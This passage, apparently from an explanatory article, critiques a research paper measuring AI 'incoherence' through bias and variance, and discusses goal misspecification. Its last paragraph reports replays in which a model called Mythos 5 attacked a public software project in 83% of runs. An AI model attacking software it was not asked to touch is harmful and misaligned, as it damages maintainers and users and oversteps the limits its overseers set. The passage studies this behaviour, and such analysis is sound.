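Other readers questioned what causes the inconsistency. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the questions would make longer attempts vary more, whichever model answered them. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

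The results are also weak evidence about badly specified goals. Hägele and colleagues believe that the goals in their tasks were not seriously misspecified, since a science question has a right answer. They worry that if the training objective were wrong, that fault would account for most of the remaining error as models became more capable. A thorough search for the best plan would be most dangerous in that case.

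The measure can mislead, as the replays of Mythos 5's attack on a public software project show. If an attack counts as 1 and restraint as 0, a model that attacks in a fraction *p* of replays has an average squared error of *p*. Of that error, *p*² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so the model's error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of replays, so its error-incoherence is 17%. A model that attacked in 13% of replays would score 87%, making it much more "incoherent" only because it attacked much less often.
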